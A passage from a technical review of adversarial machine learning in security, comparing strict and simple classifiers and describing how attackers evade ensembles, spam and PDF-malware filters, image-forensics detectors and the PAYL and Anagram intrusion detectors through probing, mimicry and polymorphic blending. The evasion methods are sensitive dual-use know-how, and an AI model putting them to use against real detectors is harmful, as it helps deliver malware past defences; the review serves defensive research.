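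Sethi and colleagues report no AMD for the simple linear model, so this comparison shows only that the model was about as easy to evade as the ensemble, not that attacks on it were easier to detect or recover from. Their evidence for easier detection and recovery comes from separate experiments in which they kept half the features out of the deployed model.

### Keeping only high-confidence samples

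The basic attacker uses every probe that passed, even those that barely did. Sethi and colleagues also tested the more careful attacker from their two-feature example on all five datasets. After his 1,000 probes, this attacker trains his own ensemble of 50 linear classifiers on the probes and the answers he received, again with half the features in each. He keeps only the probes on which at least 45 of the 50 classifiers agree and generates his attack samples from them. He needs no more probes or access to the defender's data.

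The defender model in this experiment is the ensemble from the previous comparison.

| Data | AMD, basic attack | AMD, high-confidence attack | EAR, basic attack | EAR, high-confidence attack | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 10 features | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 100% |
| Mouse movements | 0.19 | 0.002 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 100% |
| Phishing | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.978 | 0.999 | 93.1% |
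| Digits 0 and 8 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.928 | 0.999 | 97.1% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.965 | 0.999 | 99.5% |

Average AMD fell from 0.50 to 0.12, and the EAR rose on every dataset. The attacks divided the defender's ensemble less often without being refused more often. Sethi and colleagues conclude that attacks on the synthetic and mouse-movement data would go completely unnoticed.

Part of the fall in AMD follows from the design of the test. The attacker's filter and the AMD measure both use 50 linear classifiers with half the features each, so the attacker is discarding the kind of sample that AMD counts. But he trained his ensemble only on his own probes, and it still predicted well which samples would divide an ensemble trained on the defender's data. Whether or not AMD measures separability, this shows that an attacker who sees only whether each probe is accepted or refused can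 avoid a monitor that looks for divided votes.

Defenders might well use such a monitor. AMD grew out of margin density drift detection, a method by Sethi and Kantardzic that monitors unlabelled traffic and raises an alarm when more inputs than usual fall in a classifier's uncertain region. In their later paper on streaming data, they acknowledge that an attacker could evade this method by avoiding the uncertain region.

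A rough calculation shows how much harder detection becomes. Suppose 5% of benign inputs divide the ensemble and attacks make up 5% of traffic. With the phishing results, the basic attack would raise the share of divided votes from 5% to about 7.9%, and the high-confidence attack to 5.7%. A common alarm threshold is an increase of three standard errors, which would require about 530 inputs for the basic attack and about 8,700 for the high-confidence attack. With the mouse-movement results, the share would fall slightly below 5%, because the attacks would divide the ensemble less often than benign inputs do.

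Sethi and colleagues don't report leakage for the high-confidence attacks, so it is unclear how close these attacks came to benign data. An attacker can get nearly every vote by moving a sample far beyond the benign cluster, so a defender who also monitors input density might still notice these attacks.

### Randomised answers

Another common defence is to make the classifier's answers partly random, so that probes mislead the attacker. Sethi and colleagues tested this by using the ensemble's share of benign votes as the probability of accepting an input. An input with 80% benign votes passes about four times in five, whereas a majority vote would always accept it.

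This randomness hinders an attacker who trusts a single answer to each probe. Some of the probes he keeps passed only by luck, and many of the attack samples he builds from them fail. The EAR fell by 22.9% on average across the five datasets. Sethi and colleagues then let the attacker submit each probe five times and keep it only if it passed every time. The EAR rose by 16.7%, to within about 5% of the EAR for an ensemble without randomness.

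As with the random-subset rule, the attacker can filter out uncertain inputs by submitting each one repeatedly. An input with half the votes passes five times in a row about 3% of the time, one with 80% of the votes 33% of the time, and one with 95% of the votes 77% of the time. This takes up to five times as many probes, although the attacker can stop testing an input at its first refusal. The value of randomness therefore depends on how strictly the defender can limit probing. The defender could also give the same answer every time an input is repeated, which would force the attacker to use slightly different copies.

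Randomness may even help a patient attacker. A majority vote gives the same answer whether an input gets 26 benign votes or 50, but randomised answers let the attacker estimate the number of benign votes by submitting the same input repeatedly. Keeping only the inputs that pass every time selects those on which the ensemble largely agrees, much as the high-confidence filter does. The resulting attacks should then cause less disagreement within the ensemble, but Sethi and colleagues report only the EAR for this experiment.

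### Retraining and replication

In their comparison of one-class and two-class models, Sethi and colleagues call retraining against attacks on the one-class model "close to impossible" because the attacks overlap the benign data in a two-feature plot, but they didn't test retraining. They could have trained a new classifier on the attack samples and an equal number of benign ones, then measured its accuracy on fresh data. An accuracy of 90%, for instance, would have shown a total variation distance of at least 0.8 between the attack and benign distributions, allowing for sampling error.

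Retraining might have partly worked. The attacker builds all his samples from the inputs he kept, so they tend to cluster, and even clusters inside the benign region can have a different distribution from benign inputs. In their 2017 tests against linear classifiers, Sethi and Kantardzic put 2,000 attack samples on a blacklist that also blocked anything close to them. The blacklist stopped an average of about 45% of the same attacker's next 2,000 samples across ten datasets. The result might not carry over to a strict model, because a blacklist inside its small acceptance region could also block many benign users.

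The choice of datasets also limits the comparison. Sethi and colleagues reasonably left out the phishing and digit data, which their one-class models fitted poorly. The three remaining datasets, two synthetic and one real, all have classes that a linear model separates perfectly on the training data. When benign data are scattered or fall into several groups, a one-class boundary either rejects many users or encloses a lot of empty space. Attacks that land in that space can be separable from benign inputs, so the trade-off could be quite different on such data.

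No independent group seems to have repeated the comparison, and AMD appears to have been little used since. In their later paper on streaming data, Sethi and Kantardzic test detection and retraining, but for a design that withholds some features from the deployed model. So far, the experiments support the claim that ensembles and randomised answers do little to stop an indiscriminate attacker who probes patiently, but they don't establish that attacks on a strict model are inseparable from benign traffic.

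## Spam and PDF malware filters that enclose benign data

One-class models fitted some of the 2018 datasets too poorly to be worth deploying, so they are a weak example of strict design. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015) make a stronger case for strict design in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*. They combine one-class and two-class classifiers, aiming to enclose benign data tightly without losing accuracy on known attacks. They tested this approach, called one-and-a-half-class (1.5C) classification, on spam and on PDF files that carry malware.

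### The risk in empty regions

The argument for enclosing benign data begins with the blind spots of two-class classifiers, which are regions with so little training data that labeling them benign barely increases training error. When there are many features, these regions make up nearly all of the feature space. If each of 500 words can be present or absent, there are about 3 × 10^150 possible emails, and a training set of 2,500 provides very little information about most of them.

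Biggio and colleagues describe the danger in terms of risk, the expected rate of error. They assume that benign users don't react to the filter, so that only malicious inputs change after deployment. If the attacker turns a malicious input x into a(x), the filter f has this much more risk in use than before the attack:

R_use(f) − R_before(f) = E[ℓ(y, f(a(x))) − ℓ(y, f(x))]

Here y is the true class, and ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The benign terms cancel, leaving only the additional missed attacks. A learner that minimises the risk before the attack does not account for this quantity.

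The proposed remedy is to label sparsely populated regions malicious. Let π be the malicious share of traffic, P the distribution of benign inputs and Q the distribution of attacks after attackers have adapted. Changing the label of a region E from benign to malicious changes the error rate by

(1 − π) × P(E) − π × Q(E)

Suppose 10% of traffic is malicious, and E contains 0.1% of benign inputs and a fifth of the adapted attacks. Classifying E as malicious adds 0.0009 to the error rate through false positives and subtracts 0.02 by catching attacks that were previously missed. The defender doesn't have to predict where attacks will appear in the feature space. Biggio and colleagues assume only that they may appear anywhere in it.

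Relabelling, like the strict rule for ten binary features, mostly blocks attacks that retraining could also have removed. The risk argument does not help with attacks that land where benign inputs are dense, and Sethi and colleagues' objection is about those attacks.

### How the 1.5C classifier works

The 1.5C classifier has two stages. In the first, three classifiers each give the input a score:

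- a two-class classifier trained on benign and malicious examples
- a one-class classifier trained on benign examples
- a one-class classifier trained on malicious examples

The second stage is another one-class classifier, the combiner, which sees only the three scores. Biggio and colleagues train it on the scores of benign examples, so it learns which combinations of scores are normal for benign inputs. The combiner in their tests is an SVM that measures similarity to its training examples. Write z(x) for the three scores of input x. The combiner accepts x if

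Σ αᵢ × exp(−γ‖z(x) − z(xᵢ)‖²)

is above a threshold. The sum runs over benign training examples xᵢ, the weights αᵢ come from training, and γ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance.

An attacker evading an ordinary two-class classifier can move an input arbitrarily far into the benign region. The combiner can reject an input that looks more benign than any real benign example, because the input's scores are unlike those of benign examples. The two-class component adds information about past attacks, which a one-class model lacks.

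However, the combiner draws its boundary around three scores computed from each benign input's hundreds of features. Many different inputs can have the same three scores, so a tight boundary may still admit inputs whose original features are far from those of any benign example.

### Spam and PDF tests

For the spam test, Biggio and colleagues used the first 5,000 emails of the TREC 2007 collection, a public benchmark. They selected the 500 most informative words from more than 20,000 and recorded only whether each appeared in an email. The attacker could add words typical of legitimate email or disguise words typical of spam, for example by writing "che4p" for "cheap". For the PDF test, they used 2,000 files and counted how often each of 114 structural keywords occurred. Removing an embedded object can break a PDF, so this attacker could only add keywords.

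Both tests used a targeted attack based on gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the change that most lowers a sample's malicious score, up to a maximum number of changes. One attacker had perfect knowledge of the filter. Another knew only the features and the type of classifier. This second attacker collected his own samples, amounting to 20% of the size of the training set, and labeled them with the filter's output. He then used them to train a copy of the filter and attacked the copy.

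Biggio and colleagues consider false positives more harmful than missed attacks in these applications. They therefore averaged the detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1%. They repeated each test on five random splits of the data and plotted the result against the number of changes allowed.

On unmodified spam, the two-class SVM and the 1.5C classifier both had very high detection rates, while the one-class SVMs did very badly. Once the attacker could change words, the two-class SVM's detection rate fell sharply, whether the attacker had perfect or limited knowledge. The 1.5C classifier's rate fell more slowly.

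The one-class SVMs did somewhat better on PDF files than on spam. When enough keywords were added to the malware, they caught more of it than the two-class SVM did. The 1.5C classifier was slightly worse than the two-class SVM on unmodified files but much better than all the others under attack.

These results show that a strict filter can still be accurate, contrary to a common complaint. On spam, a filter that only enclosed the benign data was too inaccurate to deploy, but adding knowledge of past spam produced a good one. The results also concern targeted attacks, unlike those of the 2018 experiments.

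The tests measure how many attacks pass after a given number of changes, not how closely those attacks resemble benign inputs. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017), a study of Android malware by largely the same group, does consider detection after evasion, and limits the number of changes partly because a good attack should leave little evidence of manipulation. But a small edit is only an indirect sign of stealth. A lightly edited sample is still close to the malware it came from, so a defender who compares it with benign files may find many differences.

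### Doctored images

Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2019), in *Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification*, applied the 1.5C design to photographs. They trained one detector for each of three manipulations, which were resizing, smoothing with a median filter and enhancing contrast. Each detector classifies an image as pristine or manipulated. They computed 686 features from each of 7,997 uncompressed photographs. The attacker knew everything about the detector and altered a manipulated image's pixels until the detector accepted it as pristine.

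When the attack targeted only the two-class component, it fooled that component every time but never fooled the full 1.5C detector. When it targeted the full detector, it succeeded on all 100 test images for each manipulation, although enclosure made the attacker change the images more.

| Manipulation | Distortion needed, two-class | Distortion needed, 1.5C | Successful attacks on 1.5C that its benign one-class component refuses |
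|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 0.10 | 0.17 | 99% |
| Median filter | 0.22 | 0.60 | 80% |
| Contrast | 0.27 | 0.43 | 77% |

Distortion is the mean squared change per pixel. The attacker needed 1.6 to 2.7 times as much distortion against the 1.5C detector as against the two-class detector, but even a distortion of 0.60 corresponds to a typical change of less than one grey level out of 255. The 1.5C detector was only slightly less accurate. Its area under the curve of true positives against false positives, which is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.99 on all three tasks, compared with 1 for the two-class detector.

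The last column of the table directly indicates separability, which the spam and PDF tests do not. The one-class component, which was trained on pristine images, still rejected most of the images that evaded the full detector. Its settings cap the share of training images it can reject at 12.5% for resizing and contrast, and about 3% for median filtering. If it rejected the same shares of new pristine images, the total variation distance between successful attacks and pristine images would be at least 0.87 for resizing, 0.77 for median filtering and 0.65 for contrast. Its false positive rates on new images could be higher, which would lower these bounds.

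So attacks on this fairly strict detector were probably easy to separate from benign inputs, contrary to the proposed trade-off. Part of the reason is that the detector could be stricter. Its combiner accepted images that its benign component rejected. If an analyst gave that component a veto, the detector might reject up to one pristine photograph in eight. The attack also stopped as soon as an image crossed the boundary. An attacker who continued further into the accepted region might have produced images that the component accepted too.

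The image tests also show that harmless changes can make a strict model less accurate. After JPEG compression at quality 85, which is common in everyday use, the benign one-class component for resizing was right only 71% of the time, compared with 90% for the two-class detector and 88% for the 1.5C detector.

*Employing Deep Ensemble Learning for Improving the Security of Computer Networks* (Nowroozi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) reports a stronger result for a neural-network version tested on network traffic, including a dataset from nine internet-connected devices, some of whose traffic came from botnets. One standard gradient attack succeeded 99% of the time against the two-class network and 0% of the time against the combined system. Barni and colleagues also recorded 0% when the attack targeted only the two-class component, but 100% when it targeted the whole detector, so the 0% here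 may show only that the attack did not target the combined system. Nowroozi and colleagues also replaced the one-class combiner with an ordinary neural network, and nothing in that network's design makes it enclose benign scores.

### Attacks drawn towards benign data

Whether attackers end up among benign inputs depends partly on how they search. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes a search designed to move toward benign inputs. The basic attack looks for the input x with the lowest malicious score g(x) within a permitted distance of the original sample. If the attacker has only a copy of the filter, the copy's scores are unreliable where it had no training data. Gradient descent can also stall in a flat part of the score function before reaching the accepted region.

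They therefore add a term that rewards closeness to known benign samples. The attacker minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) × Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

where the sum runs over n benign samples, k is a function that shrinks with distance, h sets how far its influence extends, and λ sets how much closeness counts. The sum estimates the density of benign data at x. With λ = 0 this is the basic attack, and with a large λ the attacker moves towards places where benign samples are common. Biggio and colleagues call this the mimicry component, by analogy with attacks that copy observed network traffic.

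In a test on handwritten digits, the basic attack changed an image of a 3 into one that a linear classifier labeled a 7, although it barely resembled a 7. With λ = 10, the result looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

In the PDF experiments, adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear SVM at a false positive rate of 0.5%. The basic attack added the keyword whose weight helped most until it reached that keyword's limit, then moved on to the next. Mimicry made this attack less successful because it made the route to evasion less direct. Against an SVM with a curved boundary, however, mimicry raised the success rate considerably, and against neural networks it was often essential. The networks had appeared robust to the basic attack only because their scores were so flat that gradient descent could hardly start.

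This supports one part of the case against strict models. Attackers may have to imitate benign files to evade a filter that draws a closed boundary around benign data, whereas imitation is unnecessary against a loose linear filter and makes the attack less efficient. The filter's design can therefore influence how separable attacks are from benign files.

In 2015, Biggio and colleagues left out the density term, explaining that an attacker could get substantially the same effect by running the basic attack from several starting points and keeping the result with the lowest malicious score. This may be a fair substitute for finding evasions, but not for studying separability, because the input with the lowest score can be far from any benign sample.

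Leaving out the density term may also have made the 1.5C classifier look more secure than it is. The combiner's similarity formula becomes very flat away from benign scores. With γ = 1, an example at distance 5 contributes a factor of e^−25, or about 10^−11, to both the similarity and its gradient. A gradient-based attack could stall there even if an acceptable input exists. Using several starting points reduces this risk, but repeating the test with the density term would show whether any of the apparent security came from stalled searches.

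Attacks can still be separable from benign traffic even with the density term. The term rewards each attack for landing where benign data are dense, but it doesn't reward the attacks for matching the overall distribution of benign data. If λ is large and nothing else constrains the attacker, his samples will cluster around a few high-density points, where a defender could notice them.

### Features that an attack must keep

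The 2013 paper also contains the best reply to the objection from separability. Biggio and colleagues accept that a tighter enclosure forces the attacker to imitate benign inputs more closely, but they point out that he may be unable to. A malicious PDF must contain a working exploit, and a malicious network packet must still attack something. If benign inputs never have the features that an exploit requires, a tight enclosure contains no working attacks for the defender to separate from benign inputs. They suggest penalizing the classifier during training for accepting regions with few benign samples, and they caution that this would probably cause more false positives.

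An attacker who can only add keywords to a PDF file may be unable to make it look benign. Suppose benign files contain a certain keyword at most three times and a piece of malware needs it five times. The attacker cannot lower that count, so no additions will bring the file inside the benign range. In 2015, Biggio and colleagues attributed a difference in the 1.5C classifier's results to this add-only restriction. Its detection fell more gradually on PDF files than on spam, where the attacker could both add and disguise words.

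The reply is weaker when some benign inputs also have the necessary feature. Let r be the share of benign inputs that have it, and suppose every working attack has it. A detector that flags the feature catches every attack at a false positive rate of r, so the total variation distance is at least 1 − r. If r = 4%, the distance is at least 0.96, but the attacker can still copy everything else from the benign inputs that have the feature. If he copies them perfectly, no detector can tell his attacks from that 4%, and the best detector with a false positive rate of 0.5% catches only 0.5/4, or 12.5%, of the attacks.

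The figure of 4% is realistic for JavaScript in PDF files. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) found JavaScript in 4% of the benign test files and 86% of the malicious ones. They call features "conserved" if an attacker cannot change them individually without breaking the attack. For one detector based on PDF structure, they identified eight conserved features among 6,087.

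EvadeML is an attack program that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a malicious PDF, then runs each new version in an isolated environment to check that it still does harm. The original detector withstood this attack for only 16 of 100 malicious files. A classifier that used only the eight conserved features withstood it for all 100, and a rule that only checked for JavaScript was also robust. Both missed too much malware at low false positive rates to be practical on ordinary files.

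Both of these classifiers use few features, so they are simple models in the sense used here, and neither encloses benign data. The reply therefore supports strict models less than it first appears to. If a defender knows which features an attack must keep, a simple model that checks them can block the attack as well as a strict one. An enclosure has the advantage when the defender doesn't know them, because it checks every feature. Ordinary training doesn't reliably find the features an attack must keep. When Tong and colleagues used an L1 penalty to select eight features from the same detector, only three were conserved, and the resulting classifier was easy to evade.

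Attackers can also hide a conserved feature from the software that measures it. Reverse mimicry inserts malicious JavaScript into a benign PDF and leaves the rest of the file normal. Some of these files evaded structural detectors' classifiers that used only conserved features, because the script was in parts of the document that the features didn't cover. Tong and colleagues also attacked a different detector by rewriting names such as "JavaScript" as character codes, which a PDF reader understands but the detector's feature extractor did not. That detector's classifier based only on conserved features missed every attack. The exploit still needed JavaScript, but the extractor no longer detected it. An enclosure built on those features could miss such attacks too, and the rest of a reverse-mimicry file already looks benign.

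There appear to be few tests from 2025 or 2026 of detectors that enclose benign data. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) tests an ordinary classifier with five categories of benign Windows software and one of malware. The attacker chooses a benign category and adds a few of its typical imports, which are references to system functions. The classifier can then assign the malware to that category, even though the attacker removes none of its original imports. A detector that encloses benign data might still reject the file if legitimate programs in the category rarely combine the two sets of imports. If they often do, the attacker has entered the benign region while keeping everything his program needs.

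### Retraining after evasion

Tong and colleagues also tested whether retraining could help detectors recover from evasion, which the 1.5C studies did not. They ran EvadeML on 40 malicious files, added the successful evasions to the training data, retrained the detector and repeated the process. After ten rounds, the detector that had withstood 16% of attacks withstood 96%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary files. A related detector improved from 2% to 98%. Attacks that had beaten these two-class models were therefore quite separable from benign files, as expected from the argument for looser models.

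The recovery was specific to EvadeML. Most of the retrained detectors failed completely against another program, which disguises malware by adding features found in benign files. Tong and colleagues got broader protection by retraining detectors on simulated attacks that changed the features directly but held the conserved ones fixed. Detectors retrained this way withstood every attack by the second program, and one withstood 98% of the attacks that used character codes, even though those attacks hid the conserved features.

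To test the trade-off directly with the same procedure, researchers could attack a 1.5C filter whose density term is switched on, retrain it on the attacks that get through, and count how many more benign files it then rejects. If the separability objection is right, that number should rise much faster than it does for a two-class filter. It should hardly rise if exploits usually have some feature that benign files lack.

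## Payload detectors and attacks that imitate normal traffic

An attacker can sometimes learn what benign data look like without probing the classifier. Someone who controls a computer that communicates with the target can watch normal packets, and someone attacking a public web server can make ordinary requests and study those. Between 2004 and 2007, researchers studied how this kind of attacker fares against detectors that inspect a packet's payload, the content it carries rather than its addresses. The attacks were targeted because each had to deliver a particular piece of malicious code.

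### A profile of byte frequencies

Wang and Stolfo, in *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2004), introduced a one-class detector called PAYL. It learns how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in normal payloads. It keeps a separate profile for each service and payload length, since a short web request and a long file upload contain different bytes. Each profile holds the mean frequency of every byte value and its standard deviation. PAYL gives a new payload the score

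score = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ| / (σᵢ + α), summed over the 256 byte values

Here xᵢ is the frequency of byte value i in the new payload, yᵢ is its mean frequency in normal traffic, and σᵢ is its standard deviation. The small constant α prevents division by zero when a byte value never appeared in training. PAYL raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 256 allows each byte value to differ from its mean by about one standard deviation on average.

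An invented example with four byte values and α = 0.01 shows how the score works.

| Byte value | Mean in normal traffic | Standard deviation | Normal packet | Plain attack | Disguised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **1.2** | **44** | **0.5** |

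With four byte values, the equivalent threshold is 4, so PAYL accepts the normal packet and flags the plain attack. Byte D, which normal traffic never contains, contributes 40 of the plain attack's 44 points. The disguised attack contains no D, and its other bytes stay close to their means, so it scores lower than the normal packet. Real packets vary around the mean, so a score that low could be suspicious, but PAYL sets no lower limit.

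PAYL also ignores the order of the bytes. A ten-byte payload with five As, three Bs and two Cs scores 0 in all 2,520 of its arrangements. So although PAYL is restrictive in the features it measures, it accepts many payloads that look nothing like normal ones.

This basic version of PAYL is called 1-gram because it counts single bytes. A 2-gram version counts pairs of adjacent bytes, which captures some of their order. Normal traffic uses few of the 65,536 possible pairs. In one set of web traffic, payloads of 1,460 bytes contained half of all byte values but only 6% of all pairs. The 2-gram profile describes normal traffic more strictly, and a payload that matches it will also match the 1-gram profile almost exactly.

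Wang and Stolfo tested the 1-gram version. On a public benchmark from 1999, it caught 57 of 97 attacks with a false positive rate below 1%. On live traffic to a Columbia University web server, it flagged the Code Red II worm and several attempts to overflow the server's memory. The live test also showed that a strict detector can flag legitimate traffic. After training on summer traffic, PAYL flagged 1.3% of packets in September, compared with less than 0.01% of the packets it had trained on. Wang and Stolfo attribute the increase to PDF uploads, which were absent in the summer and became common when students sent in applications.

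They also claimed that PAYL would resist imitation because attackers would not know what normal traffic to their victim looked like without watching it for a long time. Sethi and colleagues later based their case for simple models on this same adversarial uncertainty.

### Blending into observed traffic

Detection rates on old attacks cannot test this claim. Fogla (2007), in *Improving the Efficiency and Robustness of Intrusion Detection Systems*, points out that these rates may be much lower against an attacker who actively tries to evade the detector. Fogla, Sharif and colleagues simulated such an attacker in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006).

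A polymorphic attack changes its bytes each time it is sent, so that defenders cannot recognise it by a fixed signature. Earlier tools made the copies differ from one another but not resemble normal traffic, and PAYL caught them. A polymorphic blending attack also shapes each packet to fit the normal profile. It is a form of mimicry attack, a term researchers had already used for malicious programs that hide among normal sequences of requests to the operating system.

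The simulated attacker controls a machine that legitimately exchanges traffic with the target. He knows that the target uses PAYL and how PAYL learns, but not the exact threshold. He sends no test packets. He estimates the profile from some normal packets he observes, then re-encodes his code and adds padding so that each packet's byte frequencies come close to the estimate.

Fogla and colleagues used 15 days of web traffic to their department at Georgia Tech. They trained PAYL on 14 days of it, about 4.4 million packets, and let the attacker watch only the remaining day. The attack exploited a real flaw in Windows Media Services.

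The attacker stopped watching once further packets hardly changed his estimate. This took between 8 and 14 packets for the 1-gram profile and between 18 and 40 for the 2-gram profile, depending on packet length. At that day's average rate of traffic, he would have needed between five minutes and a little over five hours. In principle, a single packet is enough, because a detector that accepts a packet must also accept an attack with exactly the same byte frequencies.

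To evade PAYL, the attacker spread the attack code over several packets. More packets leave more room for padding, so each one can match PAYL's profile of normal traffic more closely. The table gives the smallest number of packets the attack needed to get through with the better of two re-encoding methods.

| PAYL's false positive rate | 418 bytes, 1-gram | 418 bytes, 2-gram | 730 bytes, 1-gram | 730 bytes, 2-gram | 1,460 bytes, 1-gram | 1,460 bytes, 2-gram |
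|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1% | 12 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The attack evaded PAYL at every setting, including one that would flag a tenth of normal packets. PAYL could easily detect attacks from an older polymorphic tool, however. For the longest packets, a 1-gram threshold of 243 was enough to keep false positives down to 0.01%, and PAYL could still detect all of these attacks with a threshold of 355.

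The 2-gram version was hardly better than the 1-gram version and sometimes worse. Normal packets also differ from one another in their byte pairs, so they score much higher under the 2-gram profile, and the defender has to raise the threshold to avoid false positives. At a 1% false positive rate, the threshold for the longest packets was 531 with 2-grams and 82 with 1-grams. Adding features therefore doesn't guarantee a tighter acceptance region at a given false positive rate. The 2-gram version did make the attacker watch two to three times as much traffic.

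Lowering the threshold had a clearer effect, and it produced something close to the trade-off that Sethi and colleagues described. With 418-byte packets and the 1-gram profile, an attack in five packets got through at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Lowering the threshold to flag 1% of normal packets would have blocked it, because its most unusual packet scored higher than 99% of normal packets. When PAYL flagged 10% of normal packets, the attacker needed 17 packets, all of which scored lower than the flagged 10%. The stricter threshold more than tripled the number of packets in the attack, but it also forced them into the range where most normal packets score. Lowering the threshold further to catch them would have meant flagging more than 10% of normal packets.

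The profile of normal traffic, which the attacker could reconstruct from a few packets, also gave him a target for every feature, whereas a signature would have shown him only what to avoid.

These attacks were hard to separate from normal traffic using PAYL's score, but they still contained the part that triggers the server's flaw and the instructions that decode the hidden code. Fogla and colleagues acknowledge that several other kinds of detector might catch them.

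### How hard it is to find a match

If imitation required an enormous amount of computation, a strict profile could be safe even if attackers knew it. In *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, Fogla and Lee (2006) studied this possibility by representing a detector as a finite automaton, a machine that reads a payload one byte at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The detector accepts the payload if every move is allowed. The attacker has to find an encoding key that makes the detector accept the encoded attack together with its decoding key.

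They prove that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed key works, but nobody knows a method that finds a working key quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. It turns any such formula into a detector and an attack for which a working key exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A fast way of finding keys would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

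The theorem concerns finding a match that the detector accepts. Fogla and Lee argue that for a detector that also compares frequencies, such as PAYL, finding the best match must be at least as hard, and that even coming within a fixed margin of the best is hard. They present these claims as consequences of the theorem and don't prove them separately. Fogla and colleagues had proved a related result about a simplified 2-gram detector, which accepts a payload only if every pair of adjacent bytes in the payload also appears in normal traffic.

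None of this gives a defender much protection. NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and the detectors in the proof are built to be hard to evade. A 1-gram detector that checked only which bytes appear would be easy to evade, because any attack encoded in familiar bytes would pass. More importantly, the attacker needs only a match that scores below the threshold, not the best one.

Fogla and Lee found good matches quickly on the traffic from the earlier study. For the 1-gram profile, standard optimisation software took an average of 6.5 seconds on a 2 GHz machine to come within 0.2% of the best possible encoding. The result was almost identical to that of the earlier study's simpler method. For the 2-gram profile, they used a search that repeatedly makes small improvements, which took about ten minutes and did not guarantee a result near the best. At a false positive rate of 1%, the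 smallest successful attack was 1,460 bytes against the 1-gram version and 2,190 bytes against the 2-gram version. The stricter 2-gram profile therefore took about 90 times as long to match and required an attack 1.5 times as large, but an ordinary attacker could still easily manage both.

### Simple models and attackers who watch

The simple rule checks only one of the ten binary features, so an attacker cannot learn the benign values of the other nine by probing it. But an attacker who sees a single benign input on its way to the classifier learns all ten values.

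When features are continuous, watching benign traffic also takes far fewer inputs than probing the classifier. Finding the ranges of the ten-feature strict filter took about ten million probes. If an attacker instead records the lowest and highest value of each feature in n independent benign inputs, the observed range will contain, on average, a share (n − 1)/(n + 1) of future benign values of that feature, whatever the distribution. For 40 inputs, the number that sufficed for the most demanding PAYL profile, this share is 95%. It doesn't depend on the classifier, so the attacker learns the benign ranges equally well whether the classifier is simple or strict.

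A simple model may still help if the attacker does no more than he has to. Even an attacker who knows what normal traffic looks like must do extra work to imitate all of it. The attacks on 1-gram PAYL matched its byte frequencies but left the order of the bytes abnormal, because PAYL didn't check the order. A defender could have responded by checking it. An attacker who expects that response can match the byte pairs in advance, which takes some more observation of traffic and ten minutes of computing.

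This attacker is more realistic in some applications than in others. Requests to a public website are easy to observe or generate, while another person's mouse movements or login habits are much harder to record. When benign data are private, the earlier results on probing still apply.

### Checking what an exploit must do

One defence is to rely on conserved features, as with malicious PDF files. Fogla and colleagues argue that PAYL fails because its simple statistics leave out most of the structure and meaning of normal traffic. They suggest detectors that look for executable code in a payload or analyse what its instructions would do. An attacker can disguise most of his code, but the server must be able to run the part that decodes the rest. This analysis is slower than counting bytes, which matters on a fast network, and Fogla and colleagues didn't test it against their attack.

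Another suggestion is to combine several models that use independent features, so that an attack has to satisfy all or most of them at once. It comes with a warning that a detector with too many features may fit its training data too closely and make more errors on new traffic.

Fogla and Lee instead propose removing features. Some byte sequences vary widely among normal packets, while blending attacks match them closely, so these sequences raise the scores of normal packets much more than those of attacks. Leaving them out would let the defender lower the threshold without many more false positives. The detector would then be harder to evade despite using fewer features, which would be an exception to the general contrast between strict and simple models. Their paper does not test the proposal.

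### Anagram

PAYL's designers responded with a new detector. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram* (2006), describe a system that records every short sequence of bytes, typically five bytes long, that appears in normal training traffic. It doesn't count how often each sequence occurs. A new packet's score is the share of its sequences that never appeared in training:

score = number of unfamiliar sequences / total number of sequences

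Ignoring frequencies improved accuracy. Most long sequences are too rare for reliable counts, and about a third of the different five-byte sequences in one 90-hour sample appeared only once. After training on that sample, Anagram detected all the real worms and other attacks in the test with a false positive rate of about 0.006% over the next 72 hours. A version that used frequencies detected them all only at a false positive rate of 0.09%.

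Anagram easily detects attacks that match only single-byte frequencies, because their bytes are in an unfamiliar order. Wang and colleagues therefore used the Georgia Tech group's software to adapt the blending attack, padding the packets with long web addresses from the target site, which consist of familiar byte sequences. The padding lowered the scores considerably, but at least 15% to 20% of each packet's sequences still came from the malicious code. Anagram detected every variant, although in the worst case this raised the false positive rate to about 0.1%.

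For the variants in this test, that result implies a total variation distance of about 0.999 or more between attack packets and normal ones. Attacks built with the technique that had defeated PAYL were easy to separate from normal traffic once the detector looked at longer sequences. The test doesn't show what a successful attack on Anagram would look like, because Wang and colleagues disguised only the padding. They expect that re-encoding the malicious code itself into familiar sequences would be much harder.

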